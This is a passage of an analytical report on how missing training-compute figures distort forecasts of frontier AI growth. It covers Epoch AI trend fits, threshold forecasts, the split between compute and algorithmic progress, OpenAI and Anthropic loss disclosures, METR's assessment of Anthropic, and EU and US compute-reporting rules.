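Only the seven models in the first column can show how capability changes with compute, and none of them is from 2026. Costa draws a line through them but warns that it can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, better data or changes in testing. He concludes that the missing figures are "unlikely to be ignorable", which in statistics means that an analyst probably can't treat the gaps as random.

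The capability data also have problems. METR revised its test in January 2026, and for the seven models measured on both versions, one doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting would see a change in growth caused by the revised test. METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so an error in its methods would affect most of them.

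Costa acknowledges that the audit is a selected sample. He chose systems partly because they had the records his forecast needed and partly because they were important. Every system in the table has at least one of the two measurements, as one would expect if having one made a system more likely to be included. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to AI models in general. Some open-weight models outside the sample certainly lack a compute figure. The finding about closed models from 2026 is more robust, because Epoch AI's list of the largest models contains nothing newer than mid-2025.

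### How one missing run changes the slope

A small example shows the size of the bias. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold each year for four years, and outsiders have correct figures for the first three. In the fourth year, the developer publishes nothing. One analyst assumes the third year's record still stands. Another uses the largest model from the fourth year with a known figure, an open model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

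| Year | True largest run (FLOP) | Old record kept | Largest visible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Fitted growth per year | 5.0 times | 3.1 times | 1.5 times |

For four equally spaced years, the slope of the log-linear fit is

slope = [1.5 × (y₄ − y₁) + 0.5 × (y₃ − y₂)] / 5

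where each y is the base-10 logarithm of that year's compute. From the second year to the third, compute grows fivefold, so y₃ − y₂ is 0.70. If the old record stands, the fourth year's figure is 25 times the first year's and y₄ − y₁ is 1.40. The slope is then 0.49, and 10 to the power 0.49 is 3.1. With the open model, y₄ − y₁ is only 0.40, the slope is 0.19, and growth comes out at 1.5 times.

An analyst who left out the fourth year would get the right growth rate, a factor of 5 per year. The error comes from replacing the missing figure with a smaller one. This can easily happen unintentionally, because when the largest model has no compute figure, the next model takes its place in the ranking.

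Epoch AI's top-ten rule for frontier models gives only limited protection against this distortion. A new model must be among the ten largest at its release, which requires at least about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the estimates published so far. If every new visible model were smaller than that, the series would stop. But a model of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, like the open one in the example, would qualify, and it would lower the measured growth rate if the true frontier were far above it.

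A long series is also less sensitive to its last point. With ten years of data instead of four, keeping the old record in the final year would lower the measured growth from 5 to 4.6 times a year, and using the open model would lower it to 4.0. But a long series is also slower to show a real change. Estimates from a short period can be very uncertain, as with the fit for notable models since February 2022, which has an interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times.

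The public record since 2025 looks like the third column of the table. The largest known training run grew by a factor of about 1,600, or 4.2 times a year, from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025. No larger estimate had appeared by late 2026. If Grok 4 still held the record in December 2026, growth since GPT-3 would be only 3.1 times a year.

Some of that flattening could be real. If the largest training runs had grown 5 times a year from Grok 4, they would have reached about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's largest training run. At 35 percent of their 16-bit peak speed, the roughly 100,000 chips used for Astra would have needed more than 14 months to perform that many operations. Training in 8 bits could have shortened this considerably, and another company may have had a larger run, but the little that is known about Astra suggests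 that it was below this trend.

### When the bias runs the other way

Missing figures can also make growth look too fast, most clearly when outsiders can estimate compute only for developers that advertise their scale. Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both came out in February 2025, just under two years after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10²⁵. Compute therefore grew by a factor of 5.0 per year from GPT-4 to Grok-3, but only 1.3 per year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic had said nothing about its costs, Grok-3 alone would have suggested that the compute used for leading models was growing on trend.

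Seeing only the developers that boast about large training runs doesn't distort estimates of the single largest run, as long as one of them has that run and describes it honestly. Redwood's author, however, thought it possible that public reports overstated Grok-3's compute. For the typical frontier model, the same sample would give too high a growth rate even if every claim were accurate.

Delays in adding models to the database have a similar effect on the trend for notable models. A very large model qualifies at once because of its cost, while a small one may take years to get enough citations. Large models are therefore overrepresented in recent years, which makes the trend steeper. This could inflate Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. The top-five and top-ten trends avoid the problem because small models never enter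 them.

### Ways to correct for missing models

An analyst can impute the missing figures from benchmark scores and include them in the fit. Epoch AI did this when it compared Chinese and other developers, using data from January 2025. It took the ten largest models at each date in each group and kept the language models among them, 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere. Compute grew by a factor of 2.9 a year in China after late 2021 and by a factor of 4.8 a year elsewhere.

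The imputed figures had little effect on the estimated growth rate, which depended more on how Epoch AI fitted the trend line. Allowing a bend with fewer points on either side lowered the estimate from 4.8 times a year to 4.4, and tracking only the single largest model gave 4.2. For China, a different rule for choosing between fits gave 3.5 times a year instead of 2.9. At that faster rate, Chinese developers would have needed 1.5 years instead of two to reach the level of the others.

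This result suggests that missing models distorted the trend little as of early 2025, but it is weaker evidence about late 2026. Epoch AI's published imputed figures for closed models of the earlier period, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are close to the known compute of Llama 3.1 405B, so adding them could hardly change the trend line. The imputation method assumes that the missing models turn compute into performance about as well as the known ones, and it fails for reasoning models, which now make up most of the frontier.

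Published uncertainty intervals for the growth rate of training compute don't account for missing models, because they come from resampling only the models that have compute figures. Resampling shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on which of those models are in the sample.

An analyst can calculate growth using the lowest and highest values a missing figure could have, instead of guessing the figure. The largest training run by December 2026 used at least as much compute as Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For an upper limit, OpenAI's chips could have performed about 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days if its compute grew fourfold in 2026, as some forecasters expected. Starting from GPT-3, these limits give growth of 3.1 to 5.4 times a year.

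The published growth rate of 5 times a year is near the top of this range. To stay on that path from GPT-3, the largest run would have needed about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than half of what all of OpenAI's chips could do in three months. But GPT-3 used nearly three times as much compute as any earlier model in Epoch AI's table, so a line that starts there is flatter than one fitted to the whole group of top models. The upper limit of the range also assumes that no other developer had many more chips than OpenAI and that the run lasted no more than 90 days.

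In its 2024 study, Epoch AI also fitted separate trends to the largest models of three companies. It found growth of 5 times a year for OpenAI (90 percent interval 3 to 10), 5 times for Google DeepMind (4 to 6) and 7 times for Meta (5 to 10). With separate trends, one company's undisclosed models can't distort another's trend, and the growth rate doesn't change just because a different company starts publishing.

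But each company's trend line has few points, and extending it after the company stops publishing means assuming that its compute keeps growing at the same rate, which is risky. Meta's trend was the fastest of the three in May 2024, yet Epoch AI's preliminary compute figure for Llama 4 Behemoth, announced the following year, is less than 1.4 times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. xAI's history is too short to establish a trend. Epoch AI estimates that the company's training compute grew 15-fold from Grok-2 to Grok-3 and by about a tenth from Grok-3 to Grok 4.

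**Hardware trends.** Chip sales and spending are easier to observe than training runs, so they offer a check on the growth rate measured from the database. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023, and total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. If the largest run grows 5-fold a year while capacity grows 2.6-fold, that run's share of the world's AI computing power nearly doubles each year. Part of the difference can come from longer runs and from the leading laboratories adding chips faster than everyone else (OpenAI's stock of chips grew about 4.5-fold in 2025), but neither trend can continue for many years.

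To estimate training growth from hardware growth, an analyst has to assume that developers keep giving the same share of their chips to the largest run, for the same length of time, and needs spending figures from an independent source. Epoch AI's forecast of model counts projects that investment will grow about 3 times a year, but this figure can't be used to confirm the growth in training compute because Epoch AI calculated it from that growth.

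### Forecasts of how many models pass a threshold

Two forecasts from spring 2025 predicted how many models would exceed fixed amounts of compute, and both had to deal with the missing models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for AI, set aside 40 percent of it for training released models in 2025 and 2026, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's database put growth in total compute at 6.3 times a year, while a forecast based on chips put it at 3.4. The paper gave the chip-based figure three times as much weight, which produced an estimate of 4.1.

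Kumar and Manning left out the 2024 data because the database was still incomplete for that year. They thought their median forecasts were probably too low, since the database covers only notable models, and suggested that readers use the whole interval. As a possible correction, they reran the forecast with a larger share of compute going to smaller models.

To deal with missing models, Epoch AI forecast only notable, publicly known models whose compute could be estimated, and it counted all models built on one base as a single model. It considered the missing figures a minor issue compared with the difference between its scenarios, in which the largest training cluster of 2030 costs from $30 billion to $1 trillion. For thresholds far below the frontier, it warned that the true number of models could easily be four times higher.

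Both groups tested their methods on past years. Epoch AI's two-year forecasts missed by an average of 5 models across four thresholds, and its five-year forecasts by 8.5. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023. But both groups checked their predictions against the same database they had used to make them. A model that never got a compute figure was missing from both the input data and the observed counts, so its omission couldn't count as an error.

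By late 2026, what outsiders could count was far below the forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP:

| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (90 percent interval 51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | No figure in the summary | About 30 (10–80 across scenarios) |
| Epoch AI's list, models up to mid-2025 | 33, and 22 more that it can't rule out | 2 |
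| The list with later evidence added | 34 or 35 | 4 or 5 |

The two models above 10²⁶ FLOP on Epoch AI's list are Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The last row adds Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and uses the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute based on hardware instead of the one based on benchmark scores. Astra's compute is unpublished, but its chips would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks at 35 percent utilization. The lower numbers apply if Grok 4 shares a base model with Grok-3.

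Even a count of two models can change when compute estimates change. Kumar and Manning reported in April 2025 that estimates put two public models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Claude Opus 4 had not yet been released, and Epoch AI's later list includes only Grok-3 from before that date. The other model evidently fell below the threshold because its estimate changed.

The list stopped growing in mid-2025 while developers kept releasing models, so the gap between forecast and count doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong. At the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the list had 24 models at the end of 2024 and 33 by the middle of 2025. If that pace had continued, a full count might have found about 60 by the end of 2026, in the lower part of Kumar and Manning's interval.

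For the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, we can at least use chip counts to check whether the forecasts were feasible. Thirty models would need at least 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The chips that the five best-equipped laboratories had at the end of 2025 could perform about 6.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 35 percent utilization. If half of that went to research and a tenth of the research compute went to final runs, the laboratories would have about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for released models. So 30 models were possible, particularly with the chips added during 2026, but only if developers spread their compute over many runs just above the threshold instead of using it up on a few much larger ones.

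Kumar and Manning also considered thresholds that move with the frontier, such as one covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. They forecast a steady median of 14 to 16 new models a year under that rule, while the number above any fixed threshold keeps rising. But a regulator can't apply a moving threshold correctly without knowing how much compute the largest run used. If the true record were 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the public one 5 × 10²⁶, the regulator would set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ instead of 2.5 × 10²⁶ and cover many models that the rule was meant to exclude.

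## Separating more compute from better methods when compute is secret

A model can improve because its developer used more compute, or because the developer got more out of each operation. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

Efficiency here is measured relative to a reference year. If a developer in 2026 needs a quarter of the operations that the same result took in 2025, its efficiency is 4, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2025 methods.

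Loss and benchmark scores depend on effective compute, which is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods, so an analyst can't work out either factor from the scores alone. Suppose a developer's scores show that effective compute rose 12-fold in a year. The developer may have used 3 times the compute with 4 times the efficiency, or 6 times the compute with twice the efficiency. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More benchmarks would improve the estimate of the 12-fold increase, but an analyst would still need a figure for one factor to work out the other.

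The split between compute and efficiency matters to forecasters because compute can run into limits of money, chips and power that don't apply to efficiency in the same way. If a power shortage cut the growth of compute to 1.5 times a year while efficiency kept improving at its past rate, effective compute would grow sixfold a year if that rate was fourfold, but only threefold if it was twofold. After three years the two forecasts would differ by a factor of eight. The real difference could be smaller, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

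### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Growth in efficiency is usually called algorithmic progress. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate it from compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They modeled each MMLU-Pro score, in log-odds, as the sum of four parts: the model's training compute, its release period, its developer, and a model-specific remainder. The period term captures methods that the whole field adopted, and the developer term captures what they call "secret sauce". Dividing either term by the slope for compute shows how much extra compute would have had the same effect.

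Between the first and last of the paper's three periods, improvements in methods shared across the field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, since the midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart. Developers differed by much more. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60.5 times as much. Microsoft's advantage may partly reflect compute that the equation leaves out, because it trained small models such as phi-4 on text written by a much larger model.

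Mertens and colleagues nonetheless conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two, and that growth alone could explain all of the improvement in scores.

This result depends heavily on an outside guess by LifeArchitect.ai that GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For Llama 2, Meta published enough to calculate the compute, about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would reduce the growth to between 175-fold and 590-fold. With the paper's slope unchanged, compute would then contribute 25 to 40 percent less to the improvement. The hardware estimate would also reverse the paper's finding that GPT-4.5 made poor use of its compute by OpenAI's standards. The shared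 factor of 7.5 is more reliable, because most of the 809 models are small and open.

Even with good compute figures, the answer depends on the test and on which models the analyst compares. On the MATH Level 5 mathematics problems, the shared factor was 11 instead of 7.5. The least compute any major developer used to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold during the study, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. Such a minimum tends to fall as more models come out, even if the typical developer doesn't improve.

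In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) avoided the need for secret figures by training their own models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained models on different combinations of text and recipe with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better text had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

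Patel and Han knew their compute exactly, but training Grok 4 took about 50 million times more than their largest runs. They warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity. They also think better architectures helped mainly by making very large runs possible. A small experiment can't detect that benefit, and the benefit is hard to classify as either better methods or more compute. If a new method lets a developer train on ten times as many chips without the run failing, its effect appears as more physical compute.

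If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency growth of 1.9 to 3.5 times a year would make effective compute grow about 9 to 18 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would account for 29 to 44 percent of that growth. Neither study measured the methods that leading companies keep secret, so the true share at the frontier could lie outside this range.

### OpenAI's loss figures

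In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed that companies use the measure to agree on limits to development. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

OpenAI's measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the correct token's probability, averaged over all the tokens in the test text. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47 percent.

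Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text was a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki gave rounded values for a few models. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists more precise values, along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

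| Model | Log-perplexity of its base model | AECI score of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | Not given |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which supports SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built all three on one base model. Separately trained base models would be unlikely to match so closely. If the three share a base, the 22-point difference in AECI between GPT-4o and o3 must come almost entirely from what OpenAI did after pretraining, which loss doesn't measure. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base than o3 but a lower AECI.

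OpenAI did not publish the compute used for any of these models, and Raschka wrote that he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, an analyst can at most estimate the rise in effective compute. In the scaling law without a floor, and with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, going from GPT-4o's loss to 0.76 takes

(0.904 / 0.76)^(1/0.05) ≈ 32 times more effective compute

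Even this estimate is very rough. Pachocki says nobody knows the floor for this text. With a floor of 0.4 and the same exponent, the answer would be about 840. But a formula with a floor needs a larger exponent to fit the same curve, and an exponent of 0.1 brings the answer back to 29.

Suppose that the combined factor of 32 is right and that OpenAI trained the 0.76 model on the roughly 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips it used for GPT-6 Astra. At 35 percent utilization, 90 days of pretraining would give 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 18 times the imputed figure for GPT-4o. Better methods would then have contributed a factor of only 1.8. If pretraining took 45 days, compute would have contributed a factor of 9 and methods 3.6. OpenAI hasn't published the length of the run, so an outsider can't choose between these estimates.

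### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

METR, which measures task horizons, analysed the new figures within days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the losses, plotted against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The second line still covers less than a year, and a shorter delay between training and release would also have made it steeper, since the models are plotted by release date.

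With the same exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the first line implies that effective compute grew about 1.6-fold a year, and the second implies about 50-fold. The first rate is much lower than the fivefold annual growth of frontier compute alone. OpenAI evidently wasn't putting the field's growing compute into pretraining its main products, which would be expected if it kept reusing GPT-4o's base. The second rate is far higher than chip purchases could sustain.

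One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. According to gw, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. In gw's view, OpenAI could then apply all of that research at once, on far more chips than its earlier base models had used. gw considers this the explanation that any other has to improve on, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

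Evidence from before the acceleration supports this account. In October 2025, Transformer reported that developers had paused the growth of pretraining because they lacked chips and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Josh You estimated that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI's stock of chips grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, so by early 2026 it had enough for runs that had been impractical before.

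In a footnote, OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. That agrees with gw but doesn't solve the identification problem, because it groups together research and compute, the two factors an analyst wants to separate. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, thought that gains in compute efficiency were a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

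The curve's shape could also partly reflect how the figures were measured. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord but doubts that it explains the pattern. One possible cause is a change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. A larger vocabulary generally splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale. The improvement from GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.006, and the curve would look less flat before 2026. But this can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

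The choice of text could matter in 2026 as well. If developers put more code into the training data, a model will predict code better but may not improve as much at anything else. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code was a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI had trained them on. Later models could also differ in what they were trained on, though less dramatically.

Microsoft's result weakens some of these doubts. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use the data. If OpenAI's losses had fallen only because its code had leaked into its own training data, another company's model would probably not have come so close. Suleyman did not disclose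 the model's training compute, so outsiders still lack a first pair of compute and loss figures on OpenAI's scale.

For most other companies, the comparison isn't possible yet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Suleyman warned that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. He suggested reporting bits per byte, which removes the effect of the tokenizer by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens.

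The remaining explanation is that AI models did some of the research. OpenAI says its newest models include "meaningful design contributions coming from AI", and Pachocki thinks a sudden run of AI-made advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, loss should fall more slowly over the coming year, once its training runs match its supply of chips. If AI was responsible, loss could keep falling at the same rate or faster. Publishing the compute for just two of the base models, one from before February 2026 and one from after, would narrow the possibilities much sooner.

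### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had already studied the same question at Anthropic, with access to the data that outsiders lack. Its staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave them data on training, compute and the results of unreleased models, and let them interview employees.

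The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 system card. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models.

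METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute could still have been contributing to progress, but if it grows at a steady rate, it adds the same amount to capability every year, so any increase in the pace must have another cause.

The size of the change in methods depends on how much compute was contributing earlier, and the public doesn't know that. If s is the share of the earlier pace that came from compute, and that contribution stayed constant, the pace of improvement from everything else rose by a factor of

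(1.9 − s) / (1 − s)

The factor is 2.2 if the share is one quarter, 2.8 if it is one half, and 4.6 if it is three quarters. So the same acceleration in scores could mean that methods were improving a little over twice as fast, or more than four times as fast.

METR estimated that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this figure very uncertain. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's progress. METR also warned that AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

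Two LessWrong commenters interpreted the AECI scores differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that is still updated, nostalgebraist (2024) compared Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores had also begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, long before AI agents could do much research. Anthropic's scores sped up only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the same one-time benefit of large-scale RL, arriving later.

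This reading fits METR's finding about compute, because a company can move compute from pretraining to RL and get better results without its total growing any faster. The reading conflicts with METR on how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly allows for this reading, since it says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since then.

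dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a different pattern also fits. Scores jump when Anthropic introduces Mythos, its largest family of models, and then rise at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If the jump came from Mythos's size, more compute did play a part in the apparent acceleration. That could still be consistent with METR's conclusion, because a company whose compute grows steadily over several years may spend it in occasional large steps. The training-compute data that METR saw could help to settle this, but readers of the public report can't use them.

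### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed it. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

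METR could see the compute figures, so its conclusion about compute is much better supported than an outside estimate. But a reader can't check what METR counted as training compute, whether that included generating RL attempts and synthetic data, or how large a change METR could have detected. The report also gives only a direction, with no number a reader could use to divide effective compute into its two factors.

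Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about.

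This argument is reasonable for descriptions of training methods, which a competitor could copy. It is weaker for the growth rate of compute, since a competitor can't copy Anthropic's chips. Still, a competitor that knew both capability and compute could calculate Anthropic's efficiency and learn how much there was to gain from better methods.

METR's review gives some reason not to rely on the company's public account alone. METR compared a public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

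In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had reported no sign of significant limits on algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding had changed several times during the assessment. The missing analysis would have been most useful to forecasters who expect compute to become scarce.

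The criticism grew after OpenAI published its losses. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, suspected that the unredacted report contained the same measure for Anthropic's models. He argued that the information couldn't be that commercially sensitive if OpenAI had chosen to publish it. thezvi also suggested a legal obstacle. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, and investors might ask why its prospectus had left out an important figure.

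### Anthropic's loss curve and its compute statement

Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, before the quiet period ended. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, is now the company's chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't account for RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. A limit based on loss alone would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

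Anthropic's published loss curve runs from the first Claude model of 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

Anthropic also said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took far less. 凤凰网 attributes the statement to a post on X by McCandlish, while IT之家 attributes it to Kaplan. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish added that people often overestimate Anthropic's compute and that some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier of capability.

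An upper limit like this helps with the identification problem by restricting one of the two factors. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, used 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute had grown fivefold a year, a successor in August 2026 would have used about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model below 10²⁶ FLOP used at most 2.9 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rest of its improvement must have come from better methods. This agrees with METR's conclusion, although both rely on Anthropic's own records.

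The statement also shows how loose a limit chip counts can set on training compute. The chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have performed about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have needed only about 3 percent of that capacity. The statement also casts doubt on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, unless Anthropic made its later runs smaller.

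However, 凤凰网 says the limit applies to a single training run, which may not include the training of a base model Anthropic had built earlier, or of a larger model that wrote training data for the smaller one. The limit is also said to cover "most" models, which allows for exceptions. Anthropic didn't name them, but the largest Mythos models are the obvious candidates.

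## What the law makes companies report about compute

In the European Union, developers of large models must give the authorities a compute figure, but the authorities don't have to publish it. American law currently doesn't require developers to report compute figures, although California and New York use a compute threshold to decide which developers their AI laws cover. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

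| Law | Threshold | What developers must report about compute | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation | About 10²³ FLOP | Computing resources used in training | AI Office, on request | No |
| EU AI Act, notification | 10²⁵ FLOP | Total FLOP and how the developer estimated it | European Commission | Only the model's name, on a list |
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Current and planned training, large computing clusters | Federal government | No |
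| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | No figure | | |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | No figure | | |

### The EU AI Act

The Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

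Each company must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, this documentation must cover the computing resources used in training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The public gets only a summary of the training content. In the Commission's template for that summary, companies give the amount of text in one of three broad bands, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. For a frontier model, this gives at best a lower limit for D in the formula 6 × N × D.

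The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that these models match the most advanced ones and therefore pose "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under *Article 52*, it must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

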